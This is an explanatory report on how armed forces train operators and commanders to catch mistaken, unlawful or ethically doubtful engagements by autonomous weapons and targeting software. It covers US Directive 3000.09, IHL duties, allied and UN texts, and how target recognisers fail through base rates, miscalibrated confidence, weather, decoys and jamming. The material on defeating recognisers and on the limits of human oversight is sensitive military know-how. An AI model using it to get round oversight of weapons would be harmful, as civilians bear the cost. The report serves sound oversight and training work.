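# Training operators and commanders to recognise questionable decisions by autonomous weapons

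## Autonomous weapons and the people who supervise them

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own, is arguably autonomous under today's American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Newer weapons carry software that recognises targets in camera images. Armed forces also use software that only proposes targets for a person to approve.

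Armed forces rely on people to keep autonomous weapons from attacking the wrong target. The *operator* runs or supervises the system during use. The *commander* authorises its use and limits where, for how long and against what it may operate. To *override* a system is to reject its recommendation or stop its action.

### Who selects the target

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. One widely borrowed definition comes from the US Department of Defense's policy directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

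An *autonomous* weapon selects its own targets after activation. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets inside a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Any human judgement about that attack came before launch.

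An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without waiting for anyone to approve each shot. In a mass attack there may be only a fraction of a second to fire, and waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The supervisor's job is to spot and stop engagements that shouldn't be happening, not to choose targets.

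A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including tracking, timing the shot and homing in. Early versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a munition that loiters in the air before it dives, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but a person flew them until the final dive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) likens semi-autonomous weapons to today's precision-guided weapons.

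A weapon's classification depends largely on the word "intended". The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission while an operator watches. Operators still make the final decision on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive cited by Just Security. The same machine can therefore be semi-autonomous under one set of orders and operator-supervised under another, so its operator has to know which orders apply.

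"Specific target group" is also ambiguous. The Department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The 2023 definitions don't settle whether a lone tank in the search area is still a target that the operator selected, and a person supervising the swarm might have very little time to decide.

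A *decision-support system* proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve, but does not fire. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week; people validate the targets and assign the munitions. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover such software when it is separate from any weapon. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that this boundary should change, because software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system.

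People mostly use another shorthand in public debate. A person is "in the loop" when the system can attack only with human authorisation, and "on the loop" when it attacks without authorisation but someone supervises it and can override it. A person is "out of the loop" when nobody authorises, supervises or can intervene. Horowitz points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Department instead asks that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described this standard as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the setting.

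These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new text had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that RTVI relayed in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision says that humans initiate actions in current practice, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. Operators of those systems would do less choosing and more interrupting.

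### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules apply whenever someone decides whether an attack may go ahead. They appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. They are also part of customary law, which matters because the United States never ratified the Protocol. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) explains how they apply to autonomous weapons.

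*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are trying to surrender or who are too wounded or sick to fight.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual death toll doesn't settle whether the attack was proportionate.

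*Precautions in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The override is legally important because of this duty to cancel or suspend.

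All three rules bind people, not machines. States seem to agree that people may rely on autonomous functions when applying them, within limits, but they disagree about what those limits are. One dispute that directly affects supervision concerns the requirement that an attack be directed at a "specific military objective". Some lawyers take this to include a class of targets, while others insist that for an autonomous weapon it must be one specific target. A commander who activates a weapon against "armoured vehicles in this valley" can comply only under the broader reading.

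### One engagement from planning to assessment

A hypothetical case shows who decides what. Rockets are landing on a town, and a brigade believes the launcher is hidden in farmland near a village. The brigade has a semi-autonomous loitering munition and decision-support software that analyses drone video.

The commander first decides whether the launcher is worth attacking, whether these two systems suit the terrain and the enemy's likely decoys, and what area and hours to allow. The revised American doctrine leaves commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing", and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The legal adviser, a lawyer whom Additional Protocol I requires states to make available to commanders, then checks the plan, including whether the launcher is a military objective and what stands near it. The adviser decides what to advise and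 what conditions to press for, perhaps a minimum distance from the village school, but the commander still decides whether to attack.

The software marks a long vehicle under some trees as a launcher. The operator has to decide whether it is one by comparing the mark with the video and any other available source, and may select the vehicle, reject it or ask for another look. If the vehicle has since moved to the edge of the village, outside the commander's limits, the operator refers the decision back to the commander, who decides again with the adviser's help. After launch, the operator keeps watching. If passengers start climbing out of the vehicle, the operator should break off the attack, provided the munition still allows it.

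The next stage is assessment, in which the operator reports what the munition hit. The commander decides whether to strike again and whether to keep using the software, and the legal adviser decides whether to recommend an inquiry. If the software was wrong, this stage also determines whether the next crew hears about it.

Who makes these decisions, and when, depends on the weapon. Nobody selects the vehicle when the weapon is operator-supervised, and the operator can only stop the attack. If nobody can recall the weapon, the operator can no longer make any checks, so the commander must make every judgement before activation. Bruun and colleagues note that people who configure and deploy autonomous weapons may not know exactly what the weapons will strike, where or when. The Department of Defense tries to limit this uncertainty through design, by requiring a system that cannot finish an engagement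 within the intended time and area to end it or obtain further operator input.

### Three ways to be wrong

A *questionable recommendation* is a system's proposal or action that a trained person has reason to think is mistaken, unlawful or ethically wrong. The strike on the launcher could be wrong in any of these ways.

Autonomous weapons work from target profiles, which are sets of features that their sensors and software can match, and a bus with a loaded roof rack may match a profile well enough to be taken for a target. The Department's list of causes of failure includes decoys, jamming, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. To catch a factual mistake, the operator needs to know how the system recognises things and its *operating envelope*, the conditions under which it has passed testing and been approved. Local knowledge helps as much, such as knowing that a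 bus runs along the road every morning. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

Suppose the software correctly identifies a vehicle as a launcher, but the launcher is parked against the wall of a crowded clinic. The strike may still be unlawful because the expected civilian harm is excessive. A high confidence score doesn't help the operator judge this, because it measures only whether the vehicle is a launcher. Whoever makes the judgement has to know the law and roughly what the warhead would do to the wall, and has to estimate the military value of destroying the launcher now. The commander usually makes that estimate. Experts at the workshop behind the study by Bruun and colleagues gave this sort of judgement as one reason to limit reliance on machines, because some rules depend on context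 in ways that nobody can translate into technical indicators.

Or suppose the launcher stands in an empty field and its crew are fourteen-year-old boys whom a militia has forced to serve. While they are firing rockets, the usual reading of the law allows an attack on them as on adult fighters, and the strike may satisfy all three rules. Many soldiers would still want to find another way. Operators won't arrive at that doubt through knowledge of sensors or settle it through knowledge of the law. They need some practice in moral judgement, an understanding of what the commander is trying to achieve, and a clear idea of how much freedom they have to hold fire and whom to ask.

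Written standards also give the least guidance on ethical doubts, and governments have been removing some of it. RTVI, again citing the Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats had provisions removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons at the end of a Geneva session in September 2026. One would have required attention to ethical considerations, and another would have required a human to check targets chosen by AI.

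Skill at catching one kind of fault may not carry over to the others. An operator trained to spot decoys may approve the clinic strike because the software identified the launcher correctly, and a lawyer who is expert in proportionality may never suspect an error in the case of the bus. One fault can also cause another, since a wrong estimate of how many people are in the clinic will make the legal judgement unreliable too.

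### The question for training

Training is one safeguard among several. In Directive 3000.09, the Department lists it alongside software verification, realistic testing and doctrine, and requires the armed services to certify that their operators have been trained. Other safeguards can be stronger. If a weapon cannot fire outside a set area, nobody has to notice that it has strayed, and a commander who keeps it away from villages makes it less likely to encounter civilian vehicles such as buses.

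Training also cannot give operators more time. At 12,000 identifications a week, Avengers would produce one about every fifty seconds, day and night. Many analysts can share that work, but The Cipher Brief warns of exhausted staff approving recommendations that they can no longer meaningfully re-evaluate. Even people with time to spare tend to follow the machine, which is known as *automation bias*.

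Yet design and testing leave gaps. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some for identifying targets. KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a fault that designers and testers miss and the commander's limits don't exclude will reach the operator. How many of those faults will a trained operator catch that an untrained one would miss, and how many sound recommendations will the trained operator refuse?

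## The duty to train in law and military policy

States' obligation to teach their forces the law of war long predates the need to supervise targeting software. No treaty in force sets a standard for how many machine errors an operator must catch. The rules on training people for autonomous weapons come almost entirely from military policy, which a government can change on its own, and from non-binding international texts.

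### What the treaties require

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians, and every state is a party to them. In almost the same words, each requires states to spread knowledge of its text as widely as possible, in peace and in war, and to include its study in military instruction (Articles 47, 48, 127 and 144 respectively). The Third and Fourth Conventions also require authorities who take charge of prisoners of war, or of civilians in enemy hands, to possess the text and receive special instruction in it. This additional requirement covers people who run camps and occupied towns, not those who choose targets.

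Additional Protocol I, which contains the rules on targeting, has three articles that bear on training. One of them, Article 82, creates the duty to provide legal advisers, who advise on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol and on what instruction the armed forces should receive about them. A lawyer who checks strike plans therefore also has a recognised role in shaping the training of drone crews.

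Article 83 repeats the commitment to include the law in military instruction, and requires authorities responsible for applying it in wartime to be "fully acquainted" with the text. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches of the law, and to suppress and report any that happen. Commanders must also make sure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that the people under them know their obligations, so a brigade commander can't assume that the training school has taught them.

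These articles require instruction in the law, and none of them mentions autonomy, software or any particular weapon. An operator could pass that instruction and know exactly when civilians lose their protection, yet not know that the thermal camera misidentifies buses as rocket launchers.

The Protocol arguably implies more. It is hard to see how anyone could meet the duty to verify targets through a system whose mistakes nobody has explained to them. Article 87 also obliges commanders to step in when they know that subordinates are about to commit a breach. If a commander learns that the software keeps marking ambulances as troop carriers and that the crew approves whatever it marks, Article 87 seems to require at least retraining the crew or taking the software away. But this is an inference from general duties, and it leaves each state to decide how much training is enough.

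The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but that makes little difference here. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists instructing the armed forces and providing legal advisers as duties that bind every state. The Department of Defense requires both in its own law of war programme.

### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

American policy is much more specific. The Department of Defense sets its training rules for these weapons in Directive 3000.09, whose current known text took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and their commanders, but it is an internal order, not a treaty or statute, and the Department can amend it or waive parts of it.

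Clause 2.9.b(7) requires *certification*, a formal finding, on stated evidence, that a person or crew may operate a given system. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must "certify that operators have been trained" in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for using it. The training should enable operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force and to use the system with care under the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. The clause also covers rules "reasonably expected" to apply, so a crew preparing at home for a deployment abroad should practise under the rules it will probably meet there.

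Read literally, the clause requires the services to certify only that training has happened. It does not require evidence that an operator can tell a sound engagement from a bad one, and it sets no pass mark or interval for retesting. A service could comply by setting a demanding test or by accepting a record of attendance.

Clause 2.9.b(8) comes closer to the skill of recognising questionable decisions. The same bodies must establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. An operator trained to this standard would know, for instance, which decoys fool the seeker. But although a service must keep the course up to date, it does not have to check that a particular commander understood it. The Department also does not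 mention automation bias in the directive, and the only bias it addresses is unintended bias in the AI.

Clause 2.12.a makes training a limit on use. It requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or in a field such as space, to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training, among other things. If a crew has trained with a loitering munition against radars in open desert, and a commander wants to send it against vehicles in a town, the crew's training doesn't match the job. Under 2.12.a that alone is a reason to train the crew first or use something else, even if the software works well.

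Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, clause 4.1.d also requires the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to verify, among other things, that tests or trials have "demonstrated" that the training, together with the interface and the doctrine, allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also verify that adequate training is available and that operators and commanders use it to understand the system's limits. The first requirement is the closest the directive comes to a test of results, because "demonstrated" means someone has to show that the training produces the judgment, not just that it took place.

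Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other objects in sudden or massed attacks. The Department therefore doesn't have to treat every defensive system as new. But these weapons depend heavily on an operator noticing that something is wrong, and only the general duties in 2.9.b and 2.12.a apply to them.

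Under clause 4.2, any of the officials who conduct the review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in "cases of urgent military need". The waiver can remove the fielding check on training, but not the duties in 2.9.b or 2.12.a. So a new weapon could be sent to war without any senior official having verified that its training works, although the service that sent it would still have to certify the operators. The clause sets no time limit on a waiver and requires no later review.

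### Commanders and targeting software

The certification clause covers only operators. The directive's glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which doesn't naturally include an officer who draws the search area and authorises a launch from a headquarters. The Department therefore requires no certificate for that officer, even though more of the judgement moves to them as the weapon does more for itself.

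There are reasons for the difference. An operator learns one system and can be examined on it, while a commander may direct a dozen different weapons in a week. Armed forces also school and select commanders in other ways, and the directive requires anyone who authorises or directs the use of these weapons to exercise the same "appropriate care" as operators. Still, general command schooling will rarely cover how a particular target recogniser performs in snow. If a commander asks for something outside a weapon's operating envelope, the only person certified on it may be a junior operator, who then has to object to a superior.

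The second gap is clause 1.1.b(7), which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive covers software that identifies, cues or prioritises targets only when that software is part of a weapon system. The Department's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system, roughly, as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency.

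If the program runs on the control station of a loitering munition and marks vehicles for the operator to choose from, it is part of the equipment that makes the weapon work. The directive therefore applies, and the service must certify the operator. The same program could instead run in a headquarters and rank vehicles from drone video, with an officer radioing the coordinates of the top-ranked one to a howitzer crew. The howitzer could fire without the program, so on a plain reading the program is not part of a weapon system, and the officer who approved the target needs no certificate under the directive.

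A headquarters program that sends each approved target digitally to the nearest launcher is harder to classify. A lawyer could call the whole network a weapon system or call the program separate equipment, and the directive has no rule for deciding between them. Yet a person must catch the same error wherever the program runs. The Department defines "target selection" as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement, which fairly describes what the headquarters program proposes. CSIS's proposal to treat such software as a weapon system would fill this gap in the directive.

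The Department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, still apply to people who use the excluded software, because they cover its AI capabilities generally. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology. But the principles do not require a certificate, and the excluded category is growing. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, including a network of AI agents for commanders, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

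### The 2026 order and the new targeting doctrine

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. No report of a new directive has surfaced since, so it isn't known whether the Department has issued one or what it would require of trainers. The Department could have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April. A new directive might be harder to keep secret, because Congress required the Department, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. Notifying the committees would not, however, make the directive public.

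The order gives little detail about training. The update is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. A separate paragraph requires an AI for National Security Curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. The curriculum should teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in accordance with the guidance and keep them up to date on what current AI can and can't do.

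Such a curriculum could reach users of decision-support systems, whom the certification clause does not cover, and also commanders if their agencies consider them relevant. But general AI literacy is much less specific than knowledge of how a particular target recogniser fails, and the memorandum does not require anyone to be tested.

The revised targeting doctrine applies to headquarters software because it sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The doctrine warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", as NDTV reported. An appendix on past difficulties with automation in targeting adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking".

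Elsewhere in the same doctrine, though, they describe conditions that make over-reliance likely. They say AI can analyse intelligence at a speed and scale far beyond human capacity, that it will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, and that commanders will need it to keep their advantage. If they are right, officers will have to check a machine that works faster than anyone can check it. They also expect AI to corroborate targets by comparing data from several platforms. An operator who sees three sources agree might take that for independent confirmation, when a single program has matched them. Trainers would have to teach people to ask how the sources came to agree.

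The American joint doctrine document says that AI-enhanced decisions call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it supplies none, and Bloomberg's account mentions no training requirement. The document's warning carries some weight because joint doctrine is authoritative guidance, which commanders follow unless exceptional circumstances justify a departure. Without a course or a test, however, each unit has to work out for itself how operators should exercise caution. Outsiders can't help much because the document, though unclassified, has not been released, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

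### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The certification clause and the fielding check both measure training against "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment".

Critics object that the standard is too vague for anyone to fail. A commander who marks a large area on a map and launches a weapon into it has exercised some judgement, and the directive provides no way to determine whether it was enough. Campaigners would prefer "meaningful human control", a stronger requirement, but states have not agreed on a definition of that either.

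The United States expanded on its 2016 defence of the phrase in a 2018 working paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. It argued that the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon, some of which a computer may perform better than a person. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has only seconds to act, so most of its judgement has to go into deciding when to switch the weapon to automatic. A crew hunting a launcher near a village may have twenty minutes to look at one vehicle. A definition strict enough for the search near the village could leave the ship undefended.

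That is a good argument against a single definition for all weapons, but not against a service writing one for each weapon, which is what an instructor needs. For weapons that go through the senior review, the reviewers must already have some idea of what level is enough, or they couldn't verify that anyone had demonstrated it. They could give instructors that idea as a standard. For the exempt weapons, nobody that senior has had to decide what level is enough.

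Instructors need to know whether they are preparing people to approve every target or to interrupt the occasional bad one, since these are different jobs. Official statements are inconsistent on this. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive contains no such requirement, and the new doctrine's writers say that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

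### Allied policy and the UN text

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Its training clause improves on both weak points of the directive's. Under the Declaration, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI, which includes commanders. The Declaration also counts decision-support systems as military AI, so an officer who works from a ranked list at headquarters needs training too. One stated purpose of the training is to reduce automation bias. But the Declaration is not legally binding, and it creates no body to check whether states provide the training.

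Britain's Ministry of Defence has a stronger rule. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, is mandatory policy within British defence. It applies to AI across defence, whether or not a program counts as part of a weapon. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". A commander who approves a program's targets should count as relevant, but how much understanding is appropriate remains as open as it is in the American phrase.

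By the middle of 2026, British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor mentioned no decision, and other NATO countries were having similar debates. If Britain lifts these requirements, some of its operators will go from choosing targets to supervising weapons that choose them. JSP 936 would still require them to understand the system, but a course built around confirming targets would not prepare them to supervise it.

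The UN text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In 2023 it called for adequate training for human operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its later drafts went further, and the version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), has two training clauses.

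Under the first, states should ensure that operators and "those in the responsible chain of command" receive appropriate guidance, training and instructions, so that they understand what the weapon can and can't do. The second is meant to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. States should train personnel to understand their instructions and the limits of the weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances where they expect to use it. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the text contains no method for doing so.

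The UN text covers commanders, but it applies to fewer systems than the American directive. It includes only a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This excludes decision-support systems and appears to exclude semi-autonomous weapons. Under the text, states "must" have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may break the law, but they "should" provide training. Training would therefore still be a recommendation if diplomats copied these lines into a treaty word for word.

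The draft kept changing after December. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text from June 2026 and draft reports from July and September. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At the same session, American and Russian diplomats reportedly had the provisions on ethical considerations and human checks of targets removed. The December clauses show where the drafting was heading, but the adopted wording may differ.

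Some of the proposed changes would have altered what supervisors need to learn. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the July draft as a baseline and add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, so supervisors would no longer have to recognise on a screen that a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

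The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's example of the problem is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has returned to civilian service by the time of the strike. An operator may have no way of seeing that change. Where states are willing to accept them, such rules are safer than a training course because the operator no longer has to judge the hard cases.

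The texts also differ in whether anyone has to follow them:

| Text | People covered by its training provisions | Does it cover separate decision-support software? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I | Armed forces generally, with added duties for commanders | They mention no particular system | Binding on the states that are parties |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators need certification; operators and commanders need to understand the system | No | Binding within the Department of Defense; waivers possible for the senior review |
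| US targeting doctrine (2026) | No training requirement reported, only a warning about over-reliance | Yes | Authoritative guidance for US forces |
| Political Declaration (2023) | People who use military AI or approve its use | Yes | Not binding |
| JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals" | Yes | Mandatory policy within British defence |
| UN rolling text (December 2025) | Operators and the chain of command | No | Not binding; a provisional draft |

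### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva in November 2026 and could have ordered negotiations on a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. States instead agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The expert group will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

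Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors can block what a large majority wants. Türkiye had already told a UN meeting that the expert group's work should not form the basis of a legally binding instrument.

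If the group keeps to its schedule, the instrument will be ready in late 2028. Even a binding protocol would enter into force only six months after twenty states had accepted it, and only for the states that did. It is unclear whether it would contain a firm duty to train, but the CCW has a precedent. Under its 1996 amended protocol on mines and booby-traps, to which the United States is a party, each party must require that its personnel receive training "commensurate with their duties and responsibilities". The same wording in a protocol on autonomous weapons would cover the commander who sets the search area as well as the operator who watches the screen.

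## What operators need to know about how these systems fail

Directive 3000.09 requires operators to understand the limitations of a system's autonomy, but leaves the services to identify those limitations for each weapon. Operators can't watch the software work, so for each way it can fail, they need to know what has gone wrong in the software, what they will see on the screen, and what they can still check.

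### False alarms and misses

A target recogniser typically gives each object in an image a score for how closely it resembles the targets in its training data. The people who set it up choose a threshold, and the program flags whatever scores above it. A false alarm is a civilian object that scores above the threshold, such as a bus with a loaded roof rack. A miss is a military object that scores below it, perhaps because a tree hides half of it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

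A false alarm appears on the screen as a box around a vehicle, exactly as a correct flag does, but the operator can check it by zooming in, switching to the thermal camera or waiting for the vehicle to move. A miss has no box, so to catch one the operator has to search the unmarked parts of the image, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Misses can also kill civilians. If the software marks people as well as vehicles and misses a family in a doorway, the operator may approve a strike on a street that looks empty.

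Operators also need to know how many flags to expect to be wrong, and a test result alone won't tell them. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are in the search area and 20 of them are military. The recogniser detects 95% of military vehicles and has a *false-alarm rate* of 2%, which means that it wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It will flag 19 of the 20 military vehicles. It will also flag 2% of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 20. So about half of its flags are wrong, even though its maker could truthfully claim that it classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would also get 98% right.)

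Now suppose only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The recogniser flags nearly all of them and still flags about 20 civilian vehicles, so only about one flag in five is right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of vehicles that are military (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The answer is 0.49 when p is 0.02 and 0.19 when p is 0.005.

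On a test range where half the vehicles are military, the same recogniser would produce 475 right flags and 10 wrong ones per 1,000 vehicles, so 98% of its flags would be right. A crew that trained there would learn to trust the flags, and could then deploy to a road where half of them are wrong. The test score does not carry over because p, the share of vehicles that are military, varies from place to place and can change within a day if the enemy pulls out or refugees arrive. The detection and false-alarm rates may change as well, since a district full of timber lorries has more things that look like launchers. Operators should ask the intelligence staff for a rough estimate of p before they start. The total number of false flags also grows with the time and area of the search, both of which the commander controls.

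A second look helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates but makes its mistakes on different vehicles. If it re-examines the 39 flagged vehicles in the first example, it will confirm about 18 of the military ones and probably none of the civilian ones. But if both sensors rely on the vehicle's outline, the roof rack will fool both, and the second look will add very little.

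### Confidence scores

Many systems show a percentage beside each flag, which the program calculates from how strongly the image matches patterns in its training data. A score of 90% does not necessarily mean that nine such flags in ten are right, though it is natural to read it that way. Operators can use the scores to judge how often the program is right only if someone has compared its scores with the facts, and only in conditions like those of the comparison.

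A targeting program's confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a case from 2021, described by an American general, in which an experimental program for finding missiles was right about 25% of the time although its confidence was 90%. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the program was trained on images of a single missile at an oblique angle, and the Air Force then used it to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. An operator would have had no warning from the screen, because a confidence figure of 90% looks the same whether or not it is accurate. Newer programs may well do better.

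A score's accuracy also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles that are military. Suppose that on the range, where half the vehicles are military, flags with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. In an area where 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, a flag with the same score has only about a 16% chance of being right, even if the vehicles look exactly as they did on the range.

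*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target is enough for an operator to attack, and what the remaining 13% means. Crews can check such scores by logging the objects the system scored highly and what they turned out to be. This takes weeks, and crews often never find out what an object was, especially if it was a vehicle they decided not to attack.

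### Conditions unlike the training data

Snow hides a vehicle's outline, rain blurs its edges and a low sun gives it a long shadow. Recognition software will assign a new type of vehicle to whichever known category it most resembles, unless the designers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects. The operator then sees the same kind of label that a familiar vehicle would get.

American headquarters use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and manage targets. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, repeated by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it was right less than 30% of the time. The figures are old for software that changes this fast. They also combine misses and false alarms in one number, so an operator couldn't tell from them whether to distrust the objects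 the system flags or the areas it leaves unmarked. Still, the drop in accuracy is a good reason to check the weather before relying on the system.

Crews can also point the camera at vehicles they already know, such as their own trucks, and check how the software labels them. If it labels a fuel truck as a launcher in fog, crews have little reason to trust its other labels until the fog clears.

Software that drafts attack plans can make similar mistakes. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, some AI-generated plans didn't work because, for example, they paired an infrared-guided weapon with cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The errors were subtle, as Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out, and so harder to catch than a plan to send tanks on an air mission. An operator who knows the weapon can catch the infrared error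 without understanding the software, but knowing only the software probably isn't enough.

### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

Test results can also mislead because an enemy will try to cause errors. Decoy builders copy the features a recogniser uses, so a good decoy may score higher than a real launcher under a net. Operators should be suspicious of a launcher parked in the open with a very high score. They should look for things the recogniser doesn't use, such as tyre tracks, the heat of a running engine, or people bringing fuel and ammunition. Careful enemies fake some of these too, but faking all of them for hours is hard.

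Camouflage mainly causes misses, so operators again need to search areas the software hasn't flagged. It can also cause false alarms indirectly. If soldiers hide a launcher under the canvas of a farm lorry, and engineers retrain the software to detect it, the new version may flag ordinary farm lorries.

Jamming affects the link or the navigation more than the recogniser. A jammed video link may give a broken or frozen picture. A frozen picture of a quiet road can look live, so operators should check that the clock on the video is still running. If the enemy feeds the drone false satellite positions, the picture stays clear but the coordinates are wrong. Operators can detect this by comparing landmarks in the image with the map.

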